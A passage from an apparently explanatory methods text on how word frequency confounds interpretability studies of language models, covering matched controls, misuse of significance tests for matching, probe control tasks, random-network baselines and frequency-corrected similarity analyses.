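vector ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

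Each *d* is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each *f* is that feature's activation, which measures how strongly the feature is present in a particular vector. There are thousands of features, but training keeps most activations at zero for any one token. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a single concept, so that a feature for possessives, for example, would be active only on words such as "their" and "whose". A feature's firing frequency is the share of tokens on which its activation is above zero.

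A few features account for much of the total activation. Zhang and Wang call a feature dominant if its average share of the activation puts it in the top quarter, and they tested whether dominant features are harder to interpret. For each feature, a language model wrote a short explanation based on passages with high activation. A second model, given only the explanation and three new passages, one each with low, medium and high activation, ranked the passages by predicted activation. The feature's score is the share of rankings that were completely correct, and random guessing would average one in six. Across more than 600 autoencoders, dominant features averaged 61.8% and the others 64.1%.

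Dominant features also differ from the others in how often they fire, and a feature that fires on many kinds of text may be harder to describe in a few words. To check this, Zhang and Wang ranked the features of each autoencoder by firing frequency and paired each dominant feature with the nearest unpaired feature from the other three quarters. They repeated the analysis with three calipers, allowing the two ranks in a pair to differ by at most 5, 10 or 20 percentile points.

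| Caliper | Dominant features that got a control | Standardized mean difference in firing frequency | Accuracy of dominant features minus others (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | – | 0.715 | −1.59 points (−2.30 to −0.89) |
| Loose (20 points) | 86.2% | 0.165 | −2.00 points (−2.85 to −1.16) |
| Primary (10 points) | 69.6% | 0.080 | −2.07 points (−3.07 to −1.07) |
| Strict (5 points) | 55.2% | 0.034 | −2.45 points (−3.67 to −1.24) |

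Only the strict caliper meets the education researchers' threshold of 0.05, but all three calipers lead to the same conclusion. If firing frequency caused the whole 1.59-point gap, and the gap shrank in proportion to the difference in frequency, the gap would be about 0.4 points under the loose caliper and 0.1 under the strict one. Both values lie well outside the reported intervals. The gap looks larger under the strict caliper, but the intervals overlap too much to conclude that closer matching increased it.

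Zhang and Wang note that they matched only firing frequency, so dominant features may still differ from the others in kind. For example, more of them might track grammar or a token's position in the text. Matching on ranks is also looser for the most frequent items, as in the neologism study.

### What closer matching costs

Under the strict caliper, 44.8% of the dominant features had no control. Losing them makes the estimate less precise, with an interval 44% wider than under the loose caliper, and can also change which features the estimate describes. A feature drops out when no similar feature is left to match it with, which is most likely at frequencies where dominant features are common and others are scarce. The strict result is therefore weak evidence about dominant features with unusual firing frequencies, which could have a larger or smaller gap.

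Comparing the retained items with the full set shows how much matching has changed the sample. Zhang and Wang do this in a separate analysis, where they match pairs of features with similar directions to pairs with dissimilar directions by how often the features fire. In the full set, 21.5% of the similar pairs fire at largely separate places in the text, compared with 21.6% in the matched subset. The shares of the three other patterns they count change by at most 2.5 points, so matching hardly altered the similar pairs in these respects. Of the dissimilar control pairs, 80% fire at largely separate places, so separate firing is not in itself a sign of anything unusual.

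Matching can also restrict a comparison to a frequency range where there is no difference to find. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared the interpretability of the most and least stable features from Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. When the two groups were matched on activation frequency, the researchers found no difference. The matching had placed both groups among the features that fire most often, and almost none of those are clearly interpretable. The researchers then divided features into frequency bands and focused on a lower band, where an earlier measure had shown the effect. Because they chose the band for that reason, the result may not hold at other frequencies.

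Each additional property to match makes suitable controls harder to find. When Kiss and colleagues matched English verbs on frequency alone, they removed 1,060 regular verbs. When they also matched on how often each verb appears in a given form rather than in its other forms, they removed at least 2,598. They cite a related warning from autism research that matching groups on IQ could exclude all the autistic children except those with very high IQs.

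A large pool avoids most of these losses. Dai and colleagues drew their matched group of random sentences from more than two million training sentences. For each of the 60,000 target sentences, they took the ten unused sentences of the same length with the closest average log-probability per word and picked one at random. If no sentence of that length was left, they picked from the ten closest in both length and frequency. This kept every target and produced the difference of about 0.02 standard deviations mentioned earlier. A smaller comparison, with 20,000 sentences per group, had a difference of 0.04. Matching on the average can still pair a sentence that contains a very rare word with one that doesn't, since log-probabilities of −2, −2 and −8 have the same average as three words at −4.

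Researchers sometimes accept a looser match than they need to. Taylor, Beith and Sereno (2020) present *LexOPS*, a program that generates word lists to a researcher's specifications. Its lists were generally more tightly controlled than those in the published studies they examined.

### Accepting a match because a test finds no difference

Many researchers use a significance test to judge a match. Its p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both lists were random samples from the same population. Kiss and colleagues treat groups as matched when p is at least 0.2. They take this kind of threshold from research on developmental disorders, where Carolyn Mervis and Bonita Klein-Tasman had proposed 0.5 or 0.2. These rules are stricter than the common practice of accepting any p above 0.05, but the size of the difference each rule allows depends on the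 number of words. The table gives the largest standardized mean difference that a standard t-test would accept with groups of equal size.

| Words per group | p above 0.05 | p at least 0.2 | p at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 2,000 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 60,000 | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.004 |

With 20 words per group, two lists can be poorly matched, differing by 0.64 standard deviations, and still pass the usual test. A cutoff on frequency alone would then label about 63% of the words correctly. The sentences that Dai and colleagues matched are among the closest matches in this literature, but they would fail all three rules, because a difference of 0.02 between groups of 60,000 gives a p-value of about 0.0005.

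Discarding words at random can even turn a failed match into a successful one. Two groups of 200 words with a standardized mean difference of 0.15 have a p-value of 0.13. If the researcher discarded half of each group and the difference stayed the same, the p-value would rise to 0.29. This matters for programs like the one by Kiss and colleagues, which improve a match by removing words. Their program also prioritizes keeping as many words as possible, so it tends to stop soon after reaching the threshold. In their tests on artificial data, the better search methods produced groups with a median p-value of 0.21. For the 85 irregular and 2,533 regular verbs that remained in the frequency match, a p-value of 0.2 corresponds to a standardized mean difference of about 0.14.

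Kiss and colleagues acknowledge that they want equivalent groups and that a significance test is not designed to establish equivalence. They suggest that future programs could estimate the probability that the groups are practically equivalent. Kover and Atwood object to the 0.5 threshold because even two groups from the same population will fail it half the time.

Sassenhagen and Alday (2016) argue in *A common misapplication of statistical inference* that researchers should not use significance tests for matching at all. A significance test uses a sample to draw conclusions about a larger population. But a researcher who has chosen 200 emotion nouns and 200 controls already knows the frequency of every word on both lists, and doesn't need to know whether emotion nouns in general are more common than other nouns. The test also doesn't measure whether the difference in frequency affects the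 result, which is what matters. Even a small difference can have a large effect if the outcome depends strongly on frequency.

A survey of papers published in the journal *Brain & Language* between 2011 and early 2013 found 86 that reported exactly known properties of their materials or participants. Of these, 58 ran significance tests on those properties, and 47 of the 58 treated a nonsignificant result as evidence that the groups matched.

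Sassenhagen and Alday recommend matching as closely as is reasonable, describing the remaining differences, and then including frequency as a predictor in the final analysis. The last step corrects for any remaining imbalance, and it works better after matching because the correction is small. They also simulated studies with a large real effect and found that significance tests on a confound would often lead researchers to reject such studies unnecessarily. This happened more than 60% of the time with 20 items per group and a confound that differed by one standard deviation. That is a good reason to adjust the analysis instead of abandoning the study, but a frequency difference that large would still be a serious problem for a study that made no adjustment.

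The habit persists in research on language models, though some researchers now add better checks. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) studied Google's Gemma 2 models using vectors built from their activations on stories about particular emotions. For each vector, Hollowell ranked all 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary by how strongly the vector favors them and looked up the rank of the emotion's name. At the first layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, the names of positive emotions had median ranks of 1,000 to 1,900, and those of negative emotions 6,700 to 11,300.

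Word frequency could explain this result, because a model might favor common words whatever they mean. Hollowell first reports that the 50 positive and 87 negative words "do not differ detectably in frequency". This check is weak, because with groups of this size, an observed standardized mean difference of up to 0.35 would not be significant in a t-test at the 5% level. The other two checks are more convincing. Positive words kept their advantage after a statistical adjustment for frequency and in subsets of words matched on frequency. In the 27-billion-parameter models, neither group ranked high at the first layer, and the adjusted difference there favored negative words.

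### What to report

How the researcher uses the controls determines which figures matter most. In their 2026 study, Ryskina and colleagues paired each neologism with a control but compared the two sets as wholes, so their results depend on how similar the sets are. Francis and colleagues compared words within pairs, so the gap in every pair matters. They limited the difference in length within each pair. To prevent small gaps in the same direction from adding up, they also required the total length of the stable words to be within one letter of the total for the declining words.

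For the emotion nouns, suppose the researcher allows a gap of at most 0.1 in base-10 log-probability, and the 12 most common nouns have no control. A table like this one, with invented figures, would describe the groups:

| | All emotion nouns | Matched emotion nouns | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 200 | 188 | 188 |
| Mean log-probability | −5.00 | −5.11 | −5.12 |
| Standard deviation | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
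| 5th percentile | −6.32 | −6.34 | −6.36 |
| 95th percentile | −3.68 | −4.03 | −4.04 |

The matched nouns and their controls are very similar in frequency, with a standardized mean difference of 0.01 and a variance ratio close to 1. But matching left out the most common emotion nouns, so the result doesn't cover them. The 95th-percentile frequency is more than twice as high among all the emotion nouns as among the matched ones.

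Studies also need to report the average signed gap between paired words, along with the median, 95th percentile and maximum of the gap's absolute size. The sign shows whether the controls are consistently rarer, while the sizes reveal large gaps that cancel out in the average. For example, if five targets are ten times more common than their controls and five others are ten times rarer, the means are equal. *Towards greater transparency in neurodevelopmental disorders research* also recommends plotting the two distributions, which can reveal a cluster or a long tail that these figures miss.

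All of these figures can make a match look closer than it is, because word counts contain sampling error. Suppose the candidate nouns have an average Zipf value of 3, and 10% of the variance in their measured values is error. If the researcher selects candidates that average 4, some will have reached that level by chance, and their true average will be about 3.9. The emotion nouns were not selected for high counts, so their measured average of 4 is about right. The true difference is therefore 0.1 Zipf points, or about 0.13 standard deviations, even though the measured difference is zero. The same errors are unlikely to recur in a second corpus, so recomputing the match with its counts would reveal the difference. If the researcher publishes the pairs and the dropped words, others can also check this.

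## WordNet categories and probes checked against matched random words

Even when a researcher reports every remaining difference between targets and controls, it can be hard to tell how much those differences help a probe. One way to find out is to run the same probe on random words with the same frequencies as the targets. He et al. did this for 35 categories of meaning in Pythia-160M. Their probes used each token's output vector, and they repeated the analysis at 32 checkpoints from the start to the end of training.

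### Categories, probes and balanced accuracy

WordNet is a lexical database that sorts word senses into 45 broad categories, such as nouns for animals, nouns for feelings and verbs of motion. He and colleagues assigned a word to a category only if at least 60% of its WordNet senses belonged to that category. They then kept the spellings that are single Pythia tokens, counting " dog" and " Dog" separately. They excluded ten categories that had fewer than 20 usable tokens, including verbs of emotion, which had 12.

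For each category, the team trained a logistic regression probe on two-thirds of the vocabulary and tested it on the rest. The probe had to separate the category's tokens from all other tokens, including word fragments, digits and punctuation. A probe for animals could therefore score much better just by detecting whole words, or words of a certain frequency.

Ordinary accuracy is useless for such a lopsided task. If 100 of 50,000 tokens name animals, a probe that always answers "not an animal" is right 99.8% of the time. Balanced accuracy gives both groups equal weight:

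balanced accuracy = (share of animal tokens labeled correctly + share of other tokens labeled correctly) / 2

The probe that never labels a token as an animal scores (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%, the same as random guessing. One that finds 80 of the 100 animals and mislabels 10% of the other tokens scores 85%. But that 10% is 4,990 tokens, so a high score doesn't mean that most of the tokens a probe labels as animals are animals.

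Across the 35 categories, the median balanced accuracy rose from 49.9% before training to 87.4% at the end.

### Three controls for token metadata

He and colleagues used three controls to test how much of this rise comes from what they call token metadata. This includes a token's frequency, its length in characters, the norm (length) of its vector, whether it starts with a space, and its class, such as lowercase word, digit or punctuation.

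The metadata probe gets these properties but no vectors, so its accuracy shows how easy a category is to guess from metadata alone. But a linear probe can only treat higher frequency as evidence for or against a category. If animal words cluster in the middle of the frequency range, with other tokens above and below, the probe can't use that pattern, although a token's vector might reveal it.

The team used matched random sets to control for token metadata. They divided the vocabulary into bins of tokens with similar metadata, then replaced each category's tokens with random ones from the same bins. If a category has 12 animal tokens that are lowercase, start with a space and have similar lengths, norms and frequencies, the random set has 12 tokens with the same properties. A new probe then tries to separate the random set from the rest of the vocabulary, using the same vectors as before.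 The random tokens have no common meaning, so any success on new tokens must come mainly from metadata. Bins give a looser match than one-to-one assignment, because tokens within a bin still differ, but they make it easy to draw many sets.

The label shuffle keeps the number of category labels in each bin fixed but assigns them to random tokens in that bin. This tests almost the same thing as the random sets, but the two differ when a bin contains few tokens from outside the category. Shuffling then leaves many real labels in place, which makes the control harder to beat. For the random sets, the team relaxed the match when a bin was empty, which makes that control less exact.

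All three controls depend on the frequency counts. He and colleagues counted tokens in a held-out sample of text instead of Pythia's training text, so sampling error may leave some frequency differences within the bins.

### Which categories beat the controls, and when

By step 512 of 143,000, 33 of the 35 categories scored above the 95th percentile of both the random sets and the shuffled labels, and by step 1000 all 35 did. The median category was 17.0 points above the median threshold at step 512 and 27.2 points above it at the end of training. The final median threshold was about 60%, so metadata can account for roughly 10 of the 37 points by which the median category beat guessing.

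The metadata probes predicted some categories well early in training. From step 512 onward, the vector probes had higher median accuracy, though the metadata probes may still have predicted some individual categories just as well.

The controls also affect when a category seems to emerge. He and colleagues call a category decodable once its accuracy is at least 55%, and at least 5 points above its starting value, for three checkpoints in a row. By this rule, 19 categories became decodable at step 256, when the median vector probe had not yet overtaken the metadata probe. Some of the earliest gains may therefore reflect frequency, which language models learn before they can make much use of context. In Pythia-1B, the median category became decodable at step 512, but the team did not run the controls on that model, so the timing there could reflect frequency too.

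One of the 35 successes, the category for nouns of relation, was also an artifact of how the team split the vocabulary. The team had first split it token by token, so " dog" could be in the training set and " Dog" in the test set. Of the category tokens in the test sets, 37% had a variant in the training set. When the team kept all variants of a word on the same side, the final median fell from 87.4% to 84.1%, and the relation category, which has 24 tokens from only 14 words, fell to 50.0% at every checkpoint. With this split, 32 categories beat both random controls at step 512 and 34 did from step 1000 onward, although the team took the thresholds from the original split.

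The random controls did not reveal this problem because they were matched one token at a time. A random set seldom contains several spellings of the same word, so its probe had no such shortcut. For a category with many variants, researchers should draw whole words as random controls and include all their spellings.

### Why 20 random sets can't give a p-value below 1/21

For each category and each checkpoint, He and colleagues drew 20 matched random sets and 20 shuffles. The p-value for either control is

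p = (1 + number of random scores at least as high as the real score) / (1 + number of random scores)

If the real category were no more decodable than a random set, its score would be equally likely to take any of the 21 ranks, so it would come first by chance once in 21 times. Even a category that beats all 20 random sets by a wide margin therefore gets p = 1/21, or 0.048. Without the ones added to the numerator and denominator, the formula would give p = 0, but 20 draws are too few to rule out chance completely.

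The 95th-percentile threshold is slightly easier to pass. With 20 scores, the usual method places it just above the second-highest. If the two highest random scores are 58% and 62%, the threshold is 58.2%. A real category scoring 60% would pass, even though one random set scored higher and the category's p-value is 2/21, or 0.095. About three of 35 meaningless categories would pass one of these controls by luck, so luck can't explain 33 or 35 passing both.

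For any single category, though, the evidence is limited. Testing 35 categories at once requires a stricter cutoff, and the common Bonferroni correction lowers it from 0.05 to 0.05/35, or about 0.0014. Reaching that cutoff takes at least 699 random sets per category. The team's 20 draws required 44,800 probes across two controls, 35 categories and 32 checkpoints. Using 699 sets at the final checkpoint alone would require slightly more, 48,930 probes.

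### How to read the possible results

The controls can disagree with each other. The table shows four possible patterns, with invented numbers.

| Vector probe, real category | Metadata probe | Vector probe, matched random sets | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 60% | 60% | The vectors contain information about the category beyond the metadata. |
| 85% | 85% | 85% | Metadata could explain the whole result. |
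| 85% | 60% | 85% | Metadata could explain the result through a pattern that the metadata probe can't use, such as a middle range of frequencies. |
| 85% | 85% | 60% | Metadata predicts the category, but the vectors don't reveal enough of it to explain 85%. |

The vectors may still encode meaning even when the random sets are as decodable as the category. A researcher can check this by training a new probe to separate the category directly from matched controls, as in the emotion example. He et al. instead compared probes that each separated one set of tokens from the whole vocabulary.

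This design also leaves part of speech uncontrolled. Suppose 20% of all tokens are nouns and a probe labels every noun as an animal. It finds all the animals and correctly rejects the 80% of tokens that aren't nouns, for a balanced accuracy of about 90%. Matched random sets contain a mixture of nouns, verbs and other tokens, so a probe can't find them this way. A higher score on animals than on the random sets shows that the vectors contain linguistic information beyond the metadata, but that information could be grammatical rather than specific to animals. Testing animal nouns against other nouns of similar frequency would distinguish these possibilities.

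### Can matching on vector norm remove meaning?

A word's frequency, spelling and length don't depend on the model, but the norm of its vector is part of the representation under study. Matching on norm could therefore remove some of the information the researcher wants to find. A longer output vector lets a token's score vary more between contexts. If animal names are likely in a few contexts and very unlikely elsewhere, that pattern of use may give them long vectors. Random tokens with equally long vectors would then share some of this information about usage, and the control would be too strict.

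This risk can't explain the positive results, because all 35 categories beat the random controls in the original analysis even though norm was among the matched properties. The risk matters more when a category fails to beat the controls, since the matching may have removed a real effect.

Matching on norm can also undo part of the frequency match. Suppose rare words and words with narrow uses, such as animal names, both tend to have long vectors. Random tokens with the same norms as animal names but broader uses will then tend to be rarer than the animal names. Exact frequency bins would prevent this, but with noisy counts some of the difference in frequency remains.

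The norm itself is also partly arbitrary. Just before applying the output vectors, Pythia multiplies each position of the hidden state by a learned number called a gain. He and colleagues point out that multiplying a gain and the bias at that position by some factor, and dividing the same position of every output vector by that factor, leaves all predictions unchanged. For example, the output vectors (0.9, 0.2) for "joy" and (0.1, 0.7) for "gravel" have norms of 0.92 and 0.71. Tripling the first gain and bias and dividing the first number of every output vector by three changes these norms to 0.36 and 0.70, so "gravel" now has the longer vector even though the predictions are the same.

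Reporting results both with and without matching on norm is therefore safest. If a category beats the random sets only when norm is left out of the bins, the result depends on norm, which may reflect meaning, frequency or the model's internal scaling.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019) had already used random labels to check probes, but for a different purpose. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, they tested whether a probe succeeds because of the representation or because the probe itself can learn the task. They studied ELMo, a 2018 model that gives a word different vectors in different sentences, and trained probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech.

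The control task assigns each distinct word a random part of speech and uses it wherever the word occurs. For example, "cat" might always be labeled a verb and "ran" an adjective. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorizing each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
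|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger neural network was barely more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but much better at memorizing, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo's vectors organize words by part of speech. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer did.

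The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify each word, which helps the probe guess its part of speech.

Selectivity doesn't remove a frequency confound, because random labels have no connection with frequency. The emotion probe from the opening example scores 90% on new words because emotion nouns are more common than the others. If the researcher gives the same 400 nouns random labels, frequency no longer helps, and accuracy on new words falls to 50%. Selectivity is then 40 points, although the probe may have detected only frequency.

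Shuffling labels within frequency bins gives the right answer here. Suppose the researcher sorts the 400 nouns into ten equal bins by frequency and shuffles the labels within each bin. The bins of more common words still contain most of the "emotion" labels, and the bins of rarer words still contain most of the "other" labels. The frequency cutoff from that example is still right about 89% of the time, so the original 90% is only about one point better.

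Control tasks also need words that appear in both the training set and the test set, because memorizing one word's label doesn't help a probe predict another's. In the WordNet study each token has a single vector, so it can't appear in both sets. A control task would therefore score close to 50%, and selectivity would only measure how far a probe's accuracy was above chance.

Li and Subramani (2025) applied the method in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, a study of 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1, using classifiers that predict a word's lemma or its inflection. They report selectivity for both tasks, but their error analysis found that the classifiers were still more accurate for forms that appeared more often in the training data, and that rare lemmas were the hardest to identify.

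### Testing on untrained networks

Another control replaces the model instead of the words. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for interpreting neural networks produce false findings similar to those in a 2009 neuroscience experiment, and that researchers should also run each method on networks with random weights. In the experiment, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, standard analysis showed apparent brain responses to the emotions in the pictures.

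The test uses the same p-value formula as the WordNet study, with random networks in place of random word sets. In one experiment, probes predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from BERT's vectors, and did far better than chance at every layer. But when the researchers randomized BERT's weights 100 times and trained new probes, no layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers still outperformed the random networks.

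Probes can do well on untrained networks because these networks preserve much of the input. Even with random weights, a word's vector usually differs from those of other words, so a probe can learn which words are typically nouns or which tend to appear in good reviews. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe labeled parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy on an untrained version of ELMo's upper layers, close to the 96.6% for the trained second layer. Selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained version and 31.4 for the trained layer, which suggests that the probe relied more on recognizing individual words in the untrained version.

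Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that in many settings, common quality scores for sparse autoencoders did not distinguish those trained on Pythia models from those trained on randomly initialized ones. A high score for a feature's explanation is therefore weak evidence that the language model learned the feature.

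An untrained network is a poor control for frequency because models learn frequency during training. Before training, Pythia's output vectors are random numbers, and the median WordNet probe scores 49.9%. A model that had learned only how common each token is would beat this baseline for any category whose word frequencies are unusual.

Randomizing only part of the network is more useful here. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also tests whether Pythia-160M represents the locations of named places, using versions that keep the trained vocabulary table but randomize the layers above it. A linear probe on the table alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. A probe after the random layers explained about 38%, clearly less than one on the trained model's final layers. Because the partly randomized versions keep any frequency information in the vocabulary table,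 they show how well a probe could do with that information and no trained layers. Trained later layers could still make frequency easier for a probe to read, so this test doesn't replace matched words.

### Shuffling within frequency deciles

Researchers can also apply a frequency-matched shuffle before training a model. In *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?*, Antall and Saha (2026) did this to test whether a tokenizer that recognizes word roots helps a model process Amharic. Many Amharic words combine a consonant root with a vowel pattern. For example, *säbbärä* ("he broke") and *säbari* ("breaker") share the root s-b-r. Their tokenizer gives words with the same root a common root token.

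A root token might help a model because it groups related words, or because some root tokens are much more common than others. To tell these explanations apart, Antall and Saha trained small models with three kinds of false roots. The scrambled version gives each word a random root. The permuted version shuffles the real roots among words, so each root still covers the same number of distinct words. The stratified version shuffles them only within deciles of word frequency, so common words get roots from other common words.

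The models then had to find names and dates in news text. The table shows how much higher F1 was with real roots than with each control. F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that combines missed items and false alarms. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

| Control | Advantage of real roots | Runs in which real roots did better | Advantage without one unusually good run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | 4.65 | 5 of 5 | 3.68 |
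| Permuted | 2.92 | 4 of 5 | 1.73 |
| Stratified | 5.21 | 4 of 5 | 3.59 |

The stratified roots did slightly worse than fully scrambled roots, by 0.56 points, a difference that Antall and Saha judge equivalent to zero within a margin of two points. If frequency explained the benefit, the stratified roots would have worked nearly as well as the real ones. But the real roots' advantage over the permuted and stratified roots was not statistically significant across training runs (p = 0.16 and 0.055). An earlier version of the experiment, with different code and a different source of roots, produced a similar advantage over scrambled roots (4.86 points) but did not include the other two controls.

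Deciles also match common words only coarsely, just as the rank limits in the neologism study do. If a vocabulary has 10,000 distinct words and frequency is inversely proportional to rank, the most common word in the top decile is 1,000 times as frequent as the least common one. Bins of equal width in log-probability avoid this, although the bins for the most common words may contain too few words to shuffle.

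## Vocabulary geometry during training and similarity comparisons with frequency removed

Frequency can distort RSA as well as probes. Papadimitriou and Prince encountered this problem when they used RSA to track the vocabulary vectors of two models through training.

### Agreement with meaning and with frequency

They analyzed 153 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and 186 of OLMo-7B, another model with public checkpoints, using only tokens that are whole words. To measure the distance between two vectors, they ranked the numbers within each vector and compared the rankings, so that a few very large numbers couldn't dominate the distance. They then correlated these distances with other sets of distances between the same words.

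The test of meaning was SimLex-999, a set of 999 word pairs that 500 people had rated for similarity. Pythia's agreement with the ratings reached roughly its final level within the first 10,000 of about 143,000 training steps, and OLMo's results were much the same. The vectors reflect similarity more than relatedness. On another set of ratings, the final Pythia model's correlation with the ratings was 0.56 for pairs that test similarity (like "car" and "truck") but only 0.21 for pairs that test relatedness (like "car" and "road").

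Agreement with grammatical categories also came early. In Pythia, it peaked after about 15% of training for parts of speech, dictionary tags and verb classes, then settled at a lower level. In OLMo, agreement with parts of speech kept rising.

Papadimitriou and Prince measured the distance between words' frequencies in two ways, by the difference in rank and by the difference in raw count in a large collection of web text. The most common word and the third most common are 2 apart by rank and 2.3 billion apart by count. Agreement with rank distances rose steadily throughout training, while agreement with count distances went up and down.

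The difference in timing suggests that frequency doesn't explain all of the agreement with meaning. If it did, agreement with SimLex should have kept growing as agreement with frequency rank grew. But frequency could still explain part of it, and Papadimitriou and Prince acknowledge that their design can't separate frequency from some of the other factors they tested. For example, function words such as "the" and "of" reached their final arrangement sooner than words like "cat", but they are also far more common. Papadimitriou and Prince compared the verb classes with random classes of the same sizes, but they didn't match the random words for frequency, whereas He and colleagues did for their category probes.

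Changes late in training are just as ambiguous. After step 20,000, the pairs that moved closest together were mostly technical nouns and their plurals, such as "photon" and "photons", which have nearly the same meaning but are also both rare. Frequency alone is an unlikely explanation, because it should also bring "photon" closer to equally rare but unrelated words, and the published list contains no such pairs.

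### Removing frequency from the distances

To separate the two influences, a researcher can build a matrix of frequency distances and hold it constant. For words *i* and *j*, the distance is

|log₁₀ fᵢ − log₁₀ fⱼ|

which is the difference between their Zipf values. "Muffin" (4) and "bedroom" (5) are therefore 1 apart. As in matching, log distances avoid the distortions that raw counts and ranks cause.

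In the opening example, 200 emotion nouns and 200 random nouns form 79,800 pairs. Suppose two nouns have an emotion distance of 0 if they belong to the same group and 1 otherwise. If the Zipf values in each group have a standard deviation of 0.4, the emotion distances correlate with the frequency distances at about 0.53. A model that arranged words only by frequency could therefore score 0.53 on a test for emotion.

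A partial correlation, calculated with the same formula as for metaphor novelty, corrects for this.

Suppose the correlation is 0.30 between model and meaning, 0.40 between model and frequency, and 0.50 between meaning and frequency. The partial correlation is then

(0.30 − 0.40 × 0.50) / √[(1 − 0.40²)(1 − 0.50²)] = 0.10 / 0.79 = 0.13

More than half of the apparent agreement with meaning disappears when frequency is held constant. Holding meaning constant instead lowers the correlation between model and frequency only from 0.40 to 0.30.

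*Analyzing analytical methods* (2020), a study of neural models of spoken language, reports a similar correction as the share of unexplained variance removed. In the example, frequency leaves 84.0% of the variance in the model's distances unexplained, and adding meaning lowers this to 82.7%. Meaning therefore removes 1.6% of the variance that frequency left unexplained, and this share equals the squared partial correlation.

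The same method can hold several properties constant. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) tested whether models place similarly concrete words closer together, controlling for frequency, length and spelling similarity. The partial correlation was 0.30 for fastText and 0.29 for word2vec, two older methods that give each word a single vector. It was 0.17 and 0.22 for two sizes of BERT, and 0.06 for GPT-2. Concreteness is therefore worth adding to the controls in a test for emotion, since emotion nouns are mostly abstract.

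Removing frequency can also increase agreement. If meaning and frequency were unrelated in the worked example, the partial correlation would be 0.33, because the adjustment would remove only noise from the model's distances. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in BERT. Frequency alone did not explain human similarity ratings, but it had a positive weight in a regression that also included cosine similarity, where it corrected for cosines that were too low for common words.

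A pair of common words and a pair of rare words can both have a frequency distance of 0, but BERT tends to give the common pair a lower cosine similarity. A researcher can account for this by also controlling for a matrix of each pair's average log frequency.

### Why a permutation test must shuffle words

The 79,800 pairs aren't independent. Each noun appears in 399 of them, so an unusual vector for "joy" changes 399 distances. The distances also constrain each other. For example, if "joy" is in the same group as "grief", and "grief" is in the same group as "envy", then "joy" and "envy" must be in the same group. Under a standard test that assumes independent pairs, a correlation of just 0.007 would be statistically significant.

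A permutation test avoids the problem if it shuffles the words rather than the individual distances. The researcher reassigns the emotion labels among the nouns, recomputes the whole emotion matrix, and correlates it with the model's distances again. Repeating this 999 times shows how large a correlation can arise by chance among 400 nouns. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* also permutes whole objects rather than separate numbers when it tests whether two models have similar sparse features.

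As with probes, the researcher can preserve the link between emotion and frequency by shuffling only within frequency bins. In the worked example, frequency alone would produce a correlation of about 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 between model and meaning. The shuffled correlations should therefore center near 0.20, and the observed 0.30 has to be clearly higher than those, not just higher than zero.

*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) trained a regression to predict similarities between words. It split the vocabulary into training words and test words before forming pairs, and formed pairs only within each set. Splitting the pairs at random could have put the same word in both training and test pairs.

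### When the effect of frequency is curved

The partial correlation assumes that model distances rise linearly with frequency distances. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* gives a reason to doubt this. It compares each word's ten nearest neighbors in different models, across 500-word windows ordered from common to rare. The overlap falls almost linearly as 1/√frequency rises. On that scale, the step from a Zipf value of 3 to 4 is about 32 times as large as the step from 6 to 7, although both are tenfold changes in frequency.

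Suppose a model's distances follow the same curve and don't depend on meaning. The table shows all six pairs of four words with Zipf values of 3, 4, 5 and 6. Only the rarest word, with a value of 3, is an emotion word.

| Zipf values of the pair | Frequency distance | Emotion distance | Model distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 3 and 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 and 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.97 |
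| 4 and 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 4 and 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 5 and 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.07 |

The model's distances correlate with emotion at 0.95 and with frequency at 0.67, and emotion correlates with frequency at 0.45. Controlling for frequency raises the correlation between model and emotion to 0.98, which makes the false result look stronger. Converting all the distances to ranks only lowers this partial correlation to 0.96.

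Computing the frequency distances from 1/√frequency would fix this example, but researchers seldom know the right curve. They can plot model distances against frequency for pairs of words with no special relation in meaning, or include several frequency matrices with different curves. Shuffling within narrow frequency bands is safer because it requires no assumption about the curve. In this example, no other word is as rare as the emotion word, so there is nothing to shuffle and the test can't produce a false positive.

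### Repeating the comparison within subsets of words

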